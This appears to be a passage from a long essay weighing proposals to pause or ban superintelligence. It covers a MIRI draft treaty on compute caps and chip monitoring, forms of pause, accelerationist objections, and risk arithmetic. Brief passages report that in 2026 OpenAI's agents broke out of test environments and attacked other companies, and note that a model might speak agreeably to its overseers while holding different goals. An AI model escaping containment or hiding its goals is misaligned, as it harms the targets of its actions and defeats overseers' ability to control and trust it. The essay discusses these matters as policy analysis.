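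### A draft treaty

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and his colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team is the most detailed plan for stopping superintelligence without a world government. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its executive council, and a technical body would do most of the daily monitoring. The draft limits the number of operations used to train a model, and it measures the computing power of groups of chips relative to Nvidia's H100, an AI chip.

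| What the draft controls | Limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Free up to 10²² operations, supervised from there to 10²⁴, banned above that | US and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve each supervised run on site |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations | The same inspectors |
| Groups of AI chips | Anything above 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility | The technical body, with inspectors, cameras and sensors |
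| Chip production | The technical body tracks output, and sellers normally may not supply countries outside the coalition | The technical body |
| Research | Work on stronger general-purpose AI, training hidden across many sites, and better AI chips is either monitored or banned | National agencies and the technical body |

Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone using unmonitored chips to exceed the cap would have to work very slowly. People could still use existing AI services and build narrow tools for medicine or self-driving cars.

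Chips are easier to control than software because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print them. Finding the chips already in use would be harder. Intelligence agencies would search for them using sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers. The US and China would also keep spying on each other, so neither would have to trust the technical body.

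MIRI's May 2026 summary sets out the penalties. A country accused of cheating has five days to respond. If the council confirms a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members may also restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas. As a last resort, they may launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. They must explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the dangerous work stops. The same rules apply to countries that never signed, so the plan avoids a world government but depends on powerful states being willing to bomb data centres in other countries.

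The draft treaty would also be hard to end. Only a unanimous council can amend it, so either superpower can keep the ban in place. A country may withdraw after a year's notice, but during that year the others can act to prevent it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. A country that tried to anyway could be attacked. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until the danger has passed, potentially for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They add that leaders might also want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power first, which would make the ban less likely to end.

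They admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises computing and tracks researchers. But they think the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good argument against an unregulated race, but a less convincing defence of a ban that lasts for decades, because officials would have time to find other uses for the powers it gave them.

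### Why the treaty bans research

Without limits on research, the cap on training would soon stop working. The cap equals the amount of computing that Barnett thought might one day be enough for an AI of human ability. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would also have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep AI below the same level of ability. The MIRI summary puts most home computers at between a third and a tenth of an H100, so after about four years the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would be only as powerful as a single home computer. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

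The table shows how much depends on the research ban. It assumes that a home computer is a fifth as fast as an H100 and that the limits on chip research stop it getting any faster. The last column assumes that superintelligence would need a thousand times the cap with today's methods, so the danger starts much later.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms despite the ban | Years until home computers match today's largest unmonitored cluster | Years if the danger starts at a thousand times the cap |
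|---|---|---|
| Threefold, as now | 4 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 28 |
| 10% | 46 | 118 |
| 1% | 440 | 1,100 |

A ban that left research alone might therefore have to cover home computers after only about a decade. A ban that cut progress to 10 per cent a year might not have to for half a century or more, and governments could avoid mass surveillance until then.

Slowing research that much would require watching a small group closely. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Everyone, however, would be barred from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen,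 thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when other publications printed similar material.

AI systems can do research too. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly let people use them freely. AI companies have since used their models much more in research. Inspectors might now have to examine what people ask these systems to do, which is more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited.

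### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three ways of stopping AI, which differ in how oppressive they might become and how likely they are to become permanent. The MIRI draft is an example of the strictest.

| Kind of pause | How it ends | Risk of becoming permanent | Risk of oppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead on safety work | A rival catches up | Low | Low, since it needs no new powers of enforcement |
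| One government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it, or other countries move ahead | Higher, especially after a popular campaign against AI | Higher, through militarised AI and coups |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | The members agree to lift it, or somebody breaks it | Highest, if enforcement is tight | Some risk of global totalitarianism |

A pause by the leading developer would be the least dangerous kind but also the shortest. Bostrom notes that it is unclear who leads and that any lead is only months long. The leader might extend the pause by persuading the next company to join, but more companies would eventually reach the same level, and sooner if training became cheaper.

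If a national moratorium exempted national security, AI work might move into the military, where the public would see less of it and a faction could use it to seize power. Bostrom thinks rules that allow AGI once it meets safety standards would be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that officials could define the standards precisely enough.

An international prohibition without military exemptions would avoid some of these problems. But loose enforcement would let the work continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries, while a system strict enough to prevent this might itself turn tyrannical. Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement, in which the US and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. This would need little surveillance and would end automatically. It suits the present, when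 frontier AI still needs enormous data centres, but would achieve little if a small company could train a dangerous model.

He also warns that if a long pause in training let other research continue until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, no government could control what happened next.

### Would governments go that far?

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Barnett in 2023, accepted for the sake of argument that an indefinite pause would require global totalitarianism. But he thought calling for a pause hardly made totalitarianism more likely, because people and states would almost certainly abandon the pause first. He found it hard to imagine Western countries accepting the kind of surveillance Bostrom described. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's people already lived in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states had been enormously influential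 in the twentieth century.

Stein-Perlman's reply is strong while AI is expensive. If governments dropped a ban now, a few companies and states would resume work, and most voters would probably prefer that to wearing cameras around their necks. If home computers were enough to build superintelligence, dropping the ban would let anybody try, and frightened voters might choose the cameras. Barnett himself wrote that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. Governments could also tighten surveillance gradually, so that voters never faced a single choice between tyranny and lifting the ban.

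Even a small increase in the chance of tyranny counts against a ban. If permanent world tyranny were as bad as extinction, a ban that raised the chance of tyranny by one percentage point would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than one point.

David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, objected that Barnett was attacking a proposal few people had made. Manheim wanted strict and lasting limits on dangerous AI, but would allow any system whose developers could show it was safe. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while letting laboratories do the research needed for better power stations. Barnett answered that he would not object to such rules if anyone knew how to write them, but that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all.

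Licensing weakens the claim that a ban would permanently diminish humanity's future, because it leaves a legal route to superintelligence. It also gives companies less reason to cheat. But it would still need policing. Manheim accepted that even if researchers learned to build safe systems, others could probably still build unsafe ones. A licensing authority would therefore have to find everyone working without a licence, and once training became cheap, it would have to watch as many people as a complete ban would require.

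Supporters of a treaty also point to nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments restrict without monitoring whole populations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrows principles from both regimes. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand inspections at short notice, though none did so in its first 25 years.

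These regimes show that countries that distrust each other can let inspectors in, but neither prevents every violation. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear treaty, North Korea left it, and all four now have nuclear weapons. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and its air force dropped sarin in 2017. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think it cannot risk even one with superintelligence, so their treaty has to work better than the ones it copies.

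Nuclear weapons are also easier to control because they require physical materials. Enriching uranium takes large plants and unusual equipment, and it does not become three times easier every year. AI chips are similar enough today for the comparison to be useful, but that would change if small, ordinary computers could do the same work. Scher and colleagues do not know whether governments could monitor home computers, and they think doing so would be morally undesirable. If the limits on research failed, a government that shared that moral view would have to let the ban lapse.

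## The accelerationist case against caution

Someone who fears that a lasting ban on superintelligence would need a police state can still support a short pause, since the pause could end before anyone built such a state. Accelerationists oppose even a short pause. They think caution is the greater danger, and some treat the loss from never building superintelligence as a reason not to slow down now.

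### What accelerationists have written

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose name plays on effective altruism, the movement many people worried about AI come from. The pseudonymous Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its founding ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic, according to Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024).

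Verdon and his co-author start from thermodynamics. Living things capture energy that can do useful work and turn it into waste heat. Drawing on the physicist Jeremy England, they claim that the universe makes arrangements of matter that do this well more probable than ones that do it badly. They see evolution as one result and intelligence as another, because intelligence helps living things find new sources of energy. They think markets do something similar for a civilisation by moving resources to the organisations that use them best. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

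Their objection to regulation follows from this picture. They argue that officials' attempts to steer a chaotic system fail because officials have simple models of it and learn about it late and imperfectly. They add that a society run from the top has no protection if its leaders become corrupt. They also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness, and infer that suppressing variety makes a society slower to adapt. They write that keeping humanity in "a static equilibrium" is "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

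Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which names Verdon's pseudonym first in a list of "patron saints". He writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die", and that a society without growth turns to infighting and eventually collapses. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it forever, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited. He lists "existential risk" among the names under which, he says, a campaign against technology has run for sixty years.

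Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, argues from the Bible. In four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he suggested that this century's Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to recordings described in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). This ruler would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires" and said they want world government in order to stop science.

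He repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and the religious magazine First Things published his essay with Sam Wolfe, "The Pope and the Antichrist", in its August/September 2026 issue. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel now regards worldwide treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums as groundwork for such a ruler, even when the people who propose them mean well. Politicians have made the case more plainly. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, whose Senate campaign Thiel financed, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

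Two statements from AI companies are milder. In February 2023 Altman wrote on OpenAI's website, in "Planning for AGI and beyond", that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever. But he also wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing used for new models.

Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" describes at length the dangers of misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs, but ends "We have no time to lose." Häggström calls the essay accelerationist because Amodei insists that pushing ahead is the only option. The label fits Andreessen better, since he thinks fears about technology are unwarranted. It fit Amodei even less after he asked the industry to slow down in September.

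### Four claims

These writers combine four claims that have different consequences for a pause.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it would mean for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation is a catastrophe | Verdon, Andreessen, Thiel | The pause is terrible if it leads to lasting stagnation, and otherwise nearly harmless |
| Each year of delay costs lives | Andreessen | The cost rises with every year |
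| A rival will build it first | Andreessen, Amodei | The pause is dangerous if one side stops alone |
| AI successors matter whether or not humans survive | Verdon | The pause protects something less important than people think |

The claim about stagnation comes closest to Bostrom's. Andreessen is probably right that a world with falling populations and no new technology would do badly. Jones's Empty Planet partly supports this, though incomes there level off above today's instead of collapsing. But a ban on superintelligence would leave most technology free to improve. To argue that the ban would cause stagnation, an accelerationist must also claim that AI is the only technology likely to produce much growth. Thiel came close to claiming this in 2025, when he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that the world would be almost completely stagnant without AI. Even if he is right, AI well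 short of superintelligence could supply the growth, so the claim is a much stronger argument against halting all AI work than against limiting the most powerful systems.

Another difficulty with Verdon's version is that Fisher's theorem describes populations in which the less fit die out and the rest carry on. Trial and error likewise works in markets because a bankrupt company doesn't take every other company with it. If one developer's mistake could kill everyone, no one would be left to learn from it, and more variety among developers would mean more chances to make it. Verdon's warning about corruption at the top is sound, but it applies to a superintelligence that ran the world as much as to a government that banned one.

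Andreessen makes the harshest version of the claim about lives, holding that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that deaths an unbuilt AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) replied by asking who was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and about the lives AI could end. The first question is now weaker than the second, because the treaty Scher and his colleagues drafted in 2025 would slow general-purpose AI in every field, though it exempts narrow medical tools.

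Deaths from delaying superintelligence can be compared with the deaths it might cause. About 62 million people die each year, and a very generous assumption is that superintelligence would have saved all of them. Reducing the chance that it kills all eight billion people by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. Anyone who calls the delay murder would have to say the same of a launch with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Andreessen's examples of preventable deaths are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and better narrow AI might prevent many of these.

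The claim about rivals conflicts with the claim about stagnation. If China will build superintelligence when America pauses, humanity will still get it, and the complaint is about who builds it. Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals, which leaves everyone worse off. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but not against a pause that the rivals join, provided each side can check on the other.

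The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* profess no particular allegiance to biological life. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars. He doesn't write that he would welcome human extinction, but his view removes much of the reason to fear being replaced by AI. He also thinks nobody need worry about successors that are intelligent but feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them. This depends on his suggestion that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence is complex enough. Nobody has shown that, and if it is false, machines with no experiences could fill the galaxies.

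Even a sound theory of what the universe favours wouldn't tell people what to want. A reader of the notes replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because nature has a use for the nutrients in her body. The physics may also give less reason to fear a permanent ban. If adaptive systems overtake static ones in the long run, as Verdon and his co-author expect, some society would eventually overtake the one that kept the ban, unless the ban covered every society.

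Andreessen doesn't share Verdon's view of successors. He writes that the machines "work for us", calls people the ultimate resource and hopes for at least 50 billion of them. Someone who agrees with him has as much reason as anyone to avoid an AI that kills people.

### From "never" to "slower"

Even if accelerationists are right that never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, slowing down might not be one, because on the total view a temporary delay loses almost none of the future's value. Their case against caution also depends on the premise that slowing down makes it substantially more likely that superintelligence is never built.

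The earlier comparison of a pause with no pause shows how much more likely, if the tiny loss from the delay itself is left out. Let *r* be the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe if nobody pauses, *r′* the chance after a pause, and *q* the chance that the pause adds of never building superintelligence. The pause is worth it when (1 − *q*)(1 − *r′*) is greater than 1 − *r*, that is, when

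*q* < (*r* − *r′*)/(1 − *r′*)

If a pause cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, the highest acceptable chance of it becoming permanent is 0.03/0.93, or about 3.2 per cent. This limit rises with both the size of the cut and the initial risk. Reducing the risk from 50 to 40 per cent would justify accepting a chance of permanence of nearly 17 per cent, while reducing it from 10 to 9 per cent would justify only 1.1 per cent.

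The rule counts an AI catastrophe and permanent relinquishment as total losses and delay as no loss. The table shows the worked case with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable chance of permanence |
|---|---|
| Both losses total, delay free | 3.2% |
| A world without superintelligence keeps half the value | 7% |
| A world without superintelligence keeps four-fifths of the value | 23% |
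| AI that replaced humanity would be worth half as much as a human future | 1.6% |
| AI that replaced humanity would be worth nine-tenths as much | 0.3% |
| The pause lasts ten years, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | 2.3% |
| Only people alive today count, 0.75% of them die each year, and the pause lasts ten years | None |

The limit depends heavily on whether one accepts Verdon's view of successors. If whatever replaced humanity were just as valuable, the limit would fall to zero, and no pause to prevent extinction would be worth any risk. Caring only about people alive today also changes the answer, because about 7 per cent of them would die during a ten-year pause, while the launch would become only three percentage points safer. A pause that was certain to end would still be worthwhile for them if it lasted no more than about four years.

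The same arithmetic applies if only one side pauses. Suppose an American pause made a rival 20 percentage points more likely to build superintelligence first, and the rival's superintelligence would be as safe but worth a fifth less. The expected loss would be 4 per cent, which is above the 3.2 per cent limit, so the pause wouldn't be worthwhile. If the pause made the rival only 10 points more likely to be first, the loss would be 2 per cent and the pause would be worthwhile.

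### Is the chance of permanence that high?

None of the accelerationist texts gives a figure for *q*. Suppose a short pause had a 50 per cent chance of becoming an open-ended ban, the top of Barnett's range for such a ban. About one in fifteen of those bans would have to be permanent to reach the 3.2 per cent limit. If only one in a thousand were, the pause would add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a permanent ban, and cutting the risk from 10 to 9.95 per cent would be enough to justify the pause. No ban in history has come close to being permanent, so one in fifteen looks much too high unless AGI enforces the ban.

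The rule also depends on how much a pause changes the chance of a permanent ban, and a pause could lower that chance by preventing a disaster, since a permanent ban might come from the panic after one. Fukushima led Germany to end nuclear power, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 led to the first real halts at a leading company. An accelerationist who fears Bostrom's permafrost should therefore want to avoid a terrible accident almost as much as a campaigner for a pause does.

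Thiel argues directly for the missing premise. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes him telling Douthat that world government is people's default answer when they think about existential risks. In the lectures he called stagnation and existential risk "complementary, not contradictory", because fear of existential risk pushes people into stagnation. He also accepts that people could destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons, in a passage Michaelson quotes in *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*.

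Without the theology, Thiel's argument is close to Caplan's warning about a world government with no neighbours, and it deserves the same weight. Thiel's lectures add little evidence that a pause would lead to such a government. Michaelson points out that people in the Bible say "peace and safety" because they ignore the coming destruction, which hardly describes people who warn of it. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* includes Yudkowsky's reply that authorities from several Christian denominations reject Thiel's identification of the Antichrist with proposals to regulate AI.

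Thiel also misdescribes the people he names, since Yudkowsky's organisation would exempt narrow AI and Bostrom has himself warned against a permanent ban.

Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's investments, and that calling regulators servants of evil leaves no way to discuss whether a particular rule is good. Thiel could be self-interested and still be right about world government. The second objection is more damaging, because whether a pause is worthwhile depends on details such as how long it lasts, who joins and how it ends.

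In his account of the 2023 debate on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship. Global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. He thought voters who dislike AI might support a ban until it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers. If he is right, a pause is much more likely to collapse than to last forever. An accelerationist can accept that and still oppose a pause by arguing that it wouldn't make AI any safer.

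### Pauses that don't reduce the risk

If *r′* is no lower than *r*, the pause is not worthwhile on the total view, however small the chance that it becomes permanent. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, argued that *r′* would probably be no lower. She expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the countries that paused and to rent computers abroad to avoid detection. The researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with companies in other countries, perhaps remotely. Governments outside the agreement would see an opportunity and invest heavily. Companies inside it would exploit loopholes in the definition of a forbidden model, and safety researchers might need official approval for experiments that could also make AI more capable.

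She also thought that safety research needs advanced models to study, and that work done before they existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that Bostrom had got some things right in 2014 and had described something like the direction that research later took.

Even doubt about whether a pause would reduce the risk greatly weakens the case for one. If a pause were equally likely to cut the risk from 10 to 7 per cent or to raise it to 12, the average risk would be 9.5 per cent, and the acceptable chance of the pause becoming permanent would fall from 3.2 to about 0.6 per cent.

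In reply, the pause advocate David Manheim pointed to the successful bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals, and argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short. To keep laboratories from moving abroad, advocates propose refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that stay out of a treaty. This was a strong answer in 2023, but it weakens as those countries learn to make their own chips.

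A pause that began only on the verge of danger would meet researchers' need for advanced models to study, but it is hard to know when danger is that close. Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 gives some support to starting late.

Belrose's evidence that safety was going well was that developers had taught language models to behave, for instance by refusing to make racist remarks. Critics answered that a system could say pleasant things to the people in charge of it and still have different goals. The events of 2026 support the critics, at least on the point that good behaviour in conversation is not enough. That year, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies.

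Manheim concluded from the debate that the disagreement is mostly about predictions, not values. People who expect AI to turn out safe oppose a pause, and most of those who don't expect this would accept evidence that a particular system is safe. In terms of the rule, the two groups disagree about *r* and *r′*.

### Sudden jumps when a pause ends

A pause might even raise the risk by causing the sudden leap that Barnett expected when developers restart. The unused computing capacity that builds up during the pause is usually called compute overhang. Gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in weaker systems before they build stronger ones, while a jump could produce a system far beyond anything they had tested.

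The size of the jump depends mostly on whether research on algorithms continues. The table shows how much more effective computing the same budget would buy after a pause, assuming the price of computing halves every two and a half years.

| Length of pause | Cheaper chips only | Algorithms also improve 10% a year | Algorithms also improve threefold a year, as now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.15 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
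| Two years | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 16 times |
| Ten years | 16 times | About 40 times | Nearly a million times |
| Twenty years | 256 times | About 1,700 times | About 900 billion times |

This is a modest worry for a short pause. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much computing to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, so even the 16-fold jump after a two-year pause is smaller than a step the industry has already taken. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have caused hardly any jump, but it would also have achieved very little. Most participants in the debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway.

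The accelerationists have a strong point that a ten-year pause that let research on algorithms continue would be far more dangerous. To address this, Scher and his colleagues would restrict that research and track chip production, which would reduce the jump but make the ban more intrusive. Governments could also lift a pause in stages. If they let developers use three times as much effective computing each year, the 40-fold jump would be spread over three to four years. Belrose doubted that governments would be that patient. Pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as countries outside the agreement caught up.

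The figures for chips may also be too high for a long pause. AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, and chipmakers would invest less if those customers stopped buying. In his 2023 post, Altman cited the overhang as a reason to start early and then move slowly, since there would be fewer spare chips to fuel a sudden advance. That reasoning is awkward for companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres, because the more chips exist when a pause begins, the further ahead someone could jump by breaking it.

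### Getting out of a pause

Belrose expected the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture war, almost unconnected to the state of safety research. She thought countries inside the agreement might quarrel over the date, perhaps violently. She also expected enforcement to become harder every year as hardware got cheaper and smaller. If enforcement collapsed, humanity would still get superintelligence, though the pause would have wasted some time and perhaps caused a jump in capabilities. A pause is more likely to become permanent if politics keeps it in place after it has stopped being useful.

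Manheim didn't believe that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant, though Barnett persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Rob Bensinger defended a complete stop, but he hoped to gain a few decades, not to end AI research for good. Advocates can also reduce the danger of a pause becoming permanent by giving it a fixed end date, although legislators can keep renewing it.

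Public opinion makes a pause harder to end. Holly Elmore, who organised protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, argued that campaigners should appeal directly to voters, because people in most Western countries dislike AI and want to stop it. She may well be right that a serious pause needs their support. But voters who want to stop AI to protect their jobs would have no reason to change their minds when researchers announced that it was safe.
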